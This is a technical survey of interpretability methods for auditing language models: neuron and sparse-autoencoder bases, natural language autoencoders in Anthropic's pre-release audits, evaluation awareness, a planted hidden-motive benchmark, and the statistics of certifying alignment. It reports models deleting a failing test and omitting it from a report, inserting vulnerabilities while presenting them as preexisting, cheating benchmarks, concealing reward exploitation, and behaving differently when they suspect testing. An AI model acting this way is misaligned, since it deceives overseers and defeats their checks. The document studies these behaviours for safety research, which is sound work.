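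At 1,000 observations, the Bayesian criterion's penalty for each fitted number is about 3.45 units of log-likelihood, compared with 1 for Akaike's. The difference could affect the account of entity retrieval that combines three mechanisms, because its lexical mechanism uses 20 of the formula's 44 fitted numbers. Suppose a researcher fits the formula with and without this mechanism to 1,000 of the model's answers. The researcher keeps the mechanism if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 20 under Akaike's criterion, or by more than 69 under the Bayesian criterion. An increase of 40 would therefore be enough to keep it under Akaike's criterion but not under the Bayesian one.

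Either verdict would be reasonable, because the criteria serve different aims. If a model has one useless adjustable number, someone using Akaike's criterion will keep it about 16% of the time, however much data they have. That does little harm to predictions. Someone using the Bayesian criterion will keep it about 0.9% of the time at 1,000 observations, and less often as data accumulate. The Bayesian criterion is therefore better for finding out which mechanism is really there, provided the right one is on the list. But it may leave out a small, real effect that would have improved predictions.

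Neither criterion gives a ready-made penalty for dictionaries. The GPT-2 dictionary contains about 19 million numbers, and in networks of this kind many different settings do nearly the same thing, so the estimates don't follow a simple bell curve. For certification, the larger obstacle is that Akaike's theorem doesn't cover situations unlike those in the tests.

### Neurons as a ready-made list

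Sparse autoencoders became popular because a network's neurons seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and the standard explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. In late 2026 several researchers challenged this view. If they are right, we can describe a network's activity with a list of neurons, without training a separate dictionary.

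The boldest version is in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turned out to be extensions of one theme. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

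These percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activity and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying heavily on a single score for "cleanliness". Even the small remainder contains many poles, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 2 to 4% of its poles would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

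*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic's alignment blog, November 2026) looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at the topics, but its effect on the output is the same for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs on different inputs. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

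Goodfire's companion paper put similar claims to more direct tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They found that:

- switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%
- a judge with a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy
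- replacing a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone

The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because even a vague description can separate passages about a topic such as Colorado from random text. The simulation test is harder because a description must also predict how strongly the neuron responds. But the simulation covers only strong activity. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

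*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), questions whether lists of neurons are short enough. The Qwen model also has a shared expert, active on every token, that Goodfire left untouched. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8%. The reply measures how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

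That is about 4,600 neurons per layer in the largest model, compared with the 50 to 150 features that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for one layer. The comparison is rough, because a sparse autoencoder usually describes a different part of the network and may distort it more. The neuron list can be much shorter for particular tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The evidence that individual neurons are readable is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that anyone can read what a large model does on a whole passage.

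### Whether the lists are useful

A list of features could be useful even if it is partly false. Karvonen and colleagues found that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. One task is to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. A method trained specifically for this scored 0.87, while Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.71 for a widely used sparse autoencoder on the same model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) and Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also found that sparse autoencoders do worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is partly because the lists are too short. Sparse autoencoders do beat the cruder method of looking for a concept in a few of the model's raw values.

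Better dictionaries might close the gap, but researchers would have trouble recognising them. Chanin found that scores on two of the benchmark's measures can get worse as a sparse autoencoder trains, and recommends dropping both. To test the rest, Chanin trained four similar designs three times each, with different random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best in each round of training. Small differences in these scores therefore can't justify choosing one list length over another.

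Results for neurons are similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

A trained classifier, however, can only find what someone has thought to label. Lists of features or neurons may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, which is one reason developers use features in release audits. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear only to hide it.

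## Verbal accounts of Claude's internal states in a pre-release audit

Readers of a list of active features or neurons must still work out what the entries mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2026, presents a method that produces a short English text instead. The method trains language models to describe Claude's activity at a single token, and Anthropic used such descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A description can mention the topic of a text, a word the model plans to write, or a suspicion that the user is a tester. Such descriptions are probably the boldest kind of explanation that developers use in these audits.

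### Training on a round trip

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the model's activity at one layer and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activity and ĥ is the rebuilt version. There are two stages:

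1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses when it receives the activity, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activity from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the first stage.

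The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

The reconstruction score is the share of the variation in the activity that the rebuilt version captures. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activity and 1 if it makes no errors. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how well the descriptions revealed facts that the activity should contain, and found that the descriptions became more informative. Some gains were small, such as the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions.

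### Invented detail

Many claims in the descriptions are false. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about themes were correct 64% of the time, claims about named entities 28%, and claims about details 24%. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

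The rates are worse for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offers several wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could still learn from the description that the text reveals someone's real name.

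When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders with the same method, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They suspect the training signal is partly responsible. The reconstructor must give a single guess, so a description that narrows the activity to two opposite possibilities gets no reward, because their average is zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activity. It kept most of the gains in useful information and reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

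A good reconstruction score is poor evidence that the claims are true. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder on deliberately false guesses in the first stage. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. This may be because the score depends mostly on a small part of the description. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the last token, scored 0.67.

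### Five claims at 90% each

If a description makes five independent claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that they are all true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the claims depend on each other, that probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. If the claims were independent, a description with one theme, two entities and two details would, at the accuracy rates for Opus 4.6, be wholly true with a probability of 0.64 × 0.28² × 0.24², or about 0.3%.

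The reconstruction score applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show which claims to drop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to identify false claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims reliably. Repetition is also a useful sign of truth, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

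They recommend reading descriptions for themes and distrusting details. Cevolani's threshold for adding a claim to a list supports this advice. The threshold is 50% if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct claim, so claims about themes pass at 64%, while claims about entities and details fail. But these percentages cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the model plans or believes.

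### Checks on the descriptions of Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent support in each case study. The first two in the table come from the audit, and the other two are later experiments on the same model.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | It took the user for a native speaker of that language | A search found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies |
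| It reported 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that | An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an answer, gave the earlier result more weight than the tool's |
| It rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | It had planned "rabbit" by the end of the first line | Steering towards "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
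| It gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one, after a system prompt that rewarded even numbers | It knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering from "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction |

For the steering checks, the researchers edited the description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity.

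The language case is the most impressive. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, the descriptions rarely mentioned any foreign language except the one the model later used. The faulty training data was a likely cause, though retraining the model without it would be a stronger test.

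In the tool case, the descriptions also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive, because no such mentions appeared earlier. The attribution graph supports the claim about the remembered answer, but it doesn't test this conclusion about deception, which is the claim that matters most for alignment. The result about rewards depends on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

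### Unspoken belief that a test is under way

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss an example in which Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the descriptions of its internal states included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

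Nobody can observe directly what the model believed. The researchers therefore changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely, and checked whether the descriptions changed too:

- They compared tests with ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, the descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.
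- They steered the model with a direction taken from prompts that told it a test was under way. Signs of awareness increased on all six evaluations, and decreased when they steered the other way.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Signs of awareness decreased or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences could be noise.

The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. If the tokens were independent, a chance of only 0.6% per description would flag 26% of transcripts. The method also counted two of 50 internal coding transcripts as aware, though both were conversations about designing evaluations. It can miss awareness too. On the blackmail test, the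 descriptions showed awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the random tokens missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

### A benchmark with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions help an auditor discover a hidden motive, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned. The model had first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The supposed study listed 52 biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

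The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to show that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's descriptions also improved results when agents could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because those agents quickly found the invented study. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

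The benefit is real but depends on some favourable choices. The researchers thought an earlier grading rubric had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to correct this. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence the new tool produces. They also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. Autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose.

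The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. Its mention of the study might therefore have come from those weights rather than from what the target was representing at that token. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to discover the motive, but it does if the description is treated as a record of what the target was computing.

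### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can pick out the right internal state and still be wrong about what the state does. Suppose a description includes the claims that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that its purpose is to help the model break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to rebuild the state's activity. If someone replaced the second claim with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activity.

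An intervention can distinguish these accounts because they predict different behaviour when someone changes the model's internal state. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but when researchers replaced its feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the swap would probably have failed.

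The experiment with deleted claims does not answer this objection, because it covered only claims about the text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, flipped individual claims and described a case in which the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though its content was false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers learn the truth. If the verbaliser swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would get every such claim backwards. The proof does not show that training leads to such codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

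Denamganaï also tested how much readers can learn from descriptions of the internal states of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model read a description and had to pick the true account of a conversation from among up to eight similar but false ones. For the baseline, it read a description from a different conversation. The right description closed only 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. Descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account came from.

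Another of these tests is closer to what an auditor needs. Denamganaï put a hint into multiple-choice questions, then ran the model again without it to establish whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this from the model's activity, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little from them about whether it had caused the answer. Descriptions of these models seem less accurate than those of Opus 4.6, so the problem may be less severe for Claude.

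Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their steering experiments provide a partial answer. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed the model's behaviour, so words about a state's role can affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the score. They add that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, it shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. This seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves don't treat the score as proof.

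Evaluation awareness is harder to check because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting could also differ between tests and ordinary use. The steering direction is somewhat more specific, because it came from prompts about testing. But steering also changes the activity that the verbaliser reads, so the descriptions could change even if the model's beliefs did not. Independent checks are therefore weakest for hidden beliefs and motives, which are what auditors most want to find.

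### Bold guesses as leads

Šekrst and Geld use Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which someone tests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders mainly for discovery. A lead doesn't have to be probable to be worth following. By Cevolani's threshold, a claim with a probability of 24% is worth pursuing if the benefit of a true lead is more than about 3.2 times the loss from a false one. In the language case, following a false lead would have taken little more than a search of the training data.

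Free text is also useful for finding questions nobody had thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have known to ask a more targeted tool whether the model thought the user was Russian. They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to that question, because the question suggests an answer.

The benchmark's success rates are more useful for discovering a planted motive than for certifying that a report is correct. If each audit has a 12% chance of finding the motive and the audits are independent, ten audits have a 72% chance of finding it at least once. At 3% per audit, the chance is 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The graders could do this because they knew the answer, but a real audit would need an independent test.

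An audit that finds nothing is much less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find a real motive 12% to 15% of the time, one clean audit lowers the developer's estimate only to about 9%. Repeated audits would lower it further, unless they all missed the motive for the same reason, such as examining the wrong layer. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words. Because it writes hundreds of tokens for each token it describes, auditors can examine only parts of long transcripts.

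For audits, Šekrst and Geld propose that claims about what a state does should pass an intervention test before they enter the record. Until then, developers should report them separately as hypotheses, along with the error rate for claims that anyone can check. The test could use the existing reconstructor. An auditor would edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes, then steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. In the tool case, the mentions of deception would remain a hypothesis until someone had tested them this way.

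## What a certificate of alignment asks of an explanation

A developer can leave a claim about a model's beliefs as an untested hypothesis, but it must still decide whether to release the model. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long safety assessment, with each new Claude model. The cards show what the company has concluded from evidence about its models' internals. Much of this evidence concerns whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests.

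### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, recognized when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, certain features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being in a test significantly less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic also stress-tested the model in unusual and extreme scenarios as part of the same assessment.

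"Safer than its predecessor" is a narrow conclusion because it only compares models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A model could do that and still have a harmful aim that none of the evaluations brings out.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it shared only with selected partners. The experiment had four steps:

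1. Write pairs of prompts in which an agent either does or does not recognise a test. Record the model's activity on both and subtract one from the other to get a direction for test awareness.
2. Find two more directions in the same way, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when nobody is watching.
3. Make control directions from pairs that have nothing to do with alignment, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".
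4. Suppress one direction at a time during simulated audits, and compare how the model behaves.

The largest effect was that the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Overall, the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, so the increase in cooperation with misuse did not come merely from disturbing the network.

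The small effects are harder to interpret. The model may behave nearly as well when it takes a situation to be real. But Anthropic suppressed each direction with about a tenth of the activity's typical strength, because stronger interventions produced strange output, so some of the model's awareness may have remained intact.

### How often the model recognised a test

Anthropic also used verbal descriptions of the model's activity, from an earlier form of the natural language autoencoder, to estimate how common this awareness was. The result depends heavily on the unit:

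| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in simulated audits | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Separate conversations within audits | 28.7%, counting only unspoken awareness |
| Whole audits | more than half |
| Single turns in ordinary coding sessions | about 0.3% |

The figure for whole audits may be too high, because some audits end with an open discussion of the test. In its summary, Anthropic put the rate at about 29% of transcripts and considered this low enough, together with its other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior".

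The percentage alone is weak support for that claim. Awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown and in high-stakes scenarios that gave the model a lot of autonomy, both among the most important for alignment. The suppression experiment is better evidence, and so is Anthropic's observation that the model's alignment scores were not obviously different in these scenarios. But the experiment used an early version of the model and a slightly different set of scenarios.

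The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, uses a different measure. Anthropic counts a transcript if its interpretability tools connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts qualified, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

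Other experiments suggest that the direction varies:

- Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.
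- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

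A developer therefore cannot correct test results by a fixed amount. The developer would need a hypothesis about what a particular model takes a particular test to be about, which is much bolder than the hypothesis that the model recognises tests.

### A state that one tool missed

A claim that something is absent from a model also depends on the tools used to look for it. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and left this out of its report. According to the verbal descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the deletion, and such thoughts appeared at about 10% of tokens. But a sparse autoencoder showed nothing about a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the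 relevant feature.

If Anthropic had used only the sparse autoencoder, it would have found no sign of this reasoning. But verbal descriptions often contain invented details, so they can show reasoning that did not occur. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about a grader influenced the deletion.

Claims that something is present are easier to support than claims that it is absent. The autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules as the model deleted the file. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise concluded from interpretability analyses that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. A few clear cases can establish that this sometimes happens, but no number of them can show that a model never plans to deceive its developers.

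### What clean tests allow

Even if a model never recognised a test, clean results could not rule out rare failures. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each use, and that a developer runs n independent tests that are typical of real use. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3. If all the tests are clean, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

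p < 3/n.

A million clean tests still allow a failure rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

Failures this rare do occur. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos Preview and earlier versions, it found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. For example, when users asked earlier versions to find vulnerabilities in software, the model occasionally inserted some and presented them as if they had already been there. If a behaviour occurs in 0.0002% of outputs, 100,000 typical tests have only an 18% chance of catching it. A 95% chance requires 1.5 million tests. Tests aimed at a particular failure can find it sooner, but only if someone has thought of that failure.

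A model might also misbehave rarely on purpose. Anthropic tested this ability by telling models to take a certain action 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, Mythos Preview should have taken it about 40 times. It never did so unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a strategy known to work. This is mildly reassuring, but a model doesn't need randomness to misbehave rarely. It could wait for an opportunity that never comes up in testing, and then the 3/n bound would not apply because the tests would not represent real use.

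### What an explanation can add

An explanation can improve on testing because it gives a reason to expect the model to behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. How much it helps depends on its residual, the uses it doesn't correctly explain. Suppose a broad explanation implies that a model behaves safely, and the explanation is right for 95% of uses. In a billion uses, the residual is 50 million, which could include all 3,000 possible failures.

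If the developer can recognise the inputs in the residual, it can run all its tests on them. A million tests without a failure are then consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million within the residual, or 150 failures in 50 million uses. This limit is a twentieth of the one from testing alone. If nobody can tell which inputs belong to the residual, the developer cannot target them, and the limit stays at 3,000 failures.

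The improvement also requires the account to hold without exception for the other 950 million uses. Suppose the evidence is 10,000 interventions on typical inputs, all with the predicted result. By the same formula, the account could still be wrong for 3 inputs in 10,000, or 285,000 of those uses. Most of these exceptions might be harmless, but the tests don't show that. An explanation supported only by sampled tests therefore has the same limit as the tests. A worst-case proof would avoid this limit, but nobody has a useful one for a whole language model.

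### Using a model only on inputs the explanation covers

A narrow exact account has no errors within its range, but it doesn't describe the model's behavior outside that range. This may be enough if the developer lets the model act only on inputs the account covers. That works for the three-digit adder, because the narrow account applies when x is below 5 and y is below 2, and a line of ordinary code can check this before the network runs.

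It is much harder to check whether a request to a language model falls within an account's range. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise covered inputs for simple retrieval tasks, but small error rates matter a lot when most inputs are uncovered. Suppose an account covers 10% of requests, and a classifier accepts all of these plus 1% of the rest. Out of a billion requests, it accepts 100 million covered ones and 9 million uncovered ones, so about one in twelve accepted requests is outside the account's range.

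To reduce this to one in a million, the classifier could accept only about one in 9 million uncovered requests. Showing that it meets this standard would take 27 million clean tests on uncovered requests. The tests would also have to include requests from people trying to fool the classifier. Since the classifier is usually also a trained model, the developer needs some reason to trust it on inputs unlike those in its tests.

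Agents create a further difficulty because their actions affect what they see next. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying within the covered range at each step, it has only a 13% chance of staying there throughout a 200-step task. The developer would have to check every step and be able to stop the task safely partway through.

Restricting use can work for a model with one well-defined job, but it would make a general assistant refuse most requests. In practice, developers restrict models in other ways. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it for defensive cybersecurity, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. These limits reduce the damage from a failure, but they don't confine the model to situations that an explanation covers.

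### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's answer

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that its probability is high enough, and how high is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we might accept a batch of ball bearings but reject a batch of polio vaccine, even if tests on a sample make it equally probable that the bearings have no defects and that the vaccine contains no live virus. Philosophers call Rudner's argument the argument from inductive risk.

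Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the vaccine example to argue instead that scientists should only report the probability of a hypothesis and let each user decide whether to act on it. The claim that the vaccine is free of live virus doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A probability that is high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey may be too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the claim once and for all, the verdict will be wrong for one of them.

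Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks this leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Levi objected to Rudner for a different reason. He argued that deciding what to believe is not the same as deciding how to act, and that only the second depends on practical values. His own rule for accepting hypotheses therefore takes no account of harm.

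Interpretability researchers can follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting how probable it is that a model has a hidden motive and leaving others to act on it. But someone at the company has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on the possible losses as well as the probability. Jeffrey would agree, since the doctor and the vet have to make the same kind of decision.

A developer also differs from Jeffrey's scientist because it decides for many people at once when it makes a model generally available. Customers can read the system card and decide whether to use the model for risky work. But people whose systems an agent might damage have no part in that decision. They cannot set a threshold of their own, so the developer has to take their potential losses into account.

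### A threshold from two losses

Suppose a model is aligned with probability p. Let R be the loss from releasing it if it is misaligned, and W the loss from withholding it if it is aligned. The expected loss is (1 − p) × R if the developer releases the model, and p × W if it withholds it. Releasing is better when (1 − p) × R is less than p × W, which means that

p > R/(R + W).

Releasing a model has a lower expected cost than withholding it if the probability p that it is aligned is above R/(R + W), where R is the cost of releasing a misaligned model and W is the cost of withholding an aligned one. This is Cevolani's threshold for adding a claim to a list, with R/W as the weight on errors. If W is 1 billion dollars and R is 100 billion, p must be above 0.990. If R is 10 trillion, p must be above 0.9999.

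We can use the threshold to work out how good an audit has to be. Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 0.9 that the model is aligned, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The last column shows what share of misaligned models the audit would have to catch for one clean result to meet the threshold.

| R/W | Probability needed | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% |
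| 100 | 0.990 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 99.91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 99.9991% |

In Anthropic's planted-motive benchmark, audits with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. If real audits caught misaligned models at that rate, one clean result would be enough in the first row but not in the others. At 15% per audit, 15 independent clean audits would be needed for the second row and 44 for the third. But repeated audits of one model with the same tools are unlikely to be independent.

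A developer can also lower the threshold by reducing R. If limited access and close monitoring cut the damage from a misaligned model by 99%, the required probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.990. This is a good reason to begin with a limited release. But the formula gives the same lower threshold to a developer that ignores 99% of the damage because other people would suffer it.

The estimates of p and R are very uncertain. Someone who distrusts all such probabilities could follow the statistician Abraham Wald and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If R is larger than W, this rule means withholding the model regardless of the audit results. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic for general use, though he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right.

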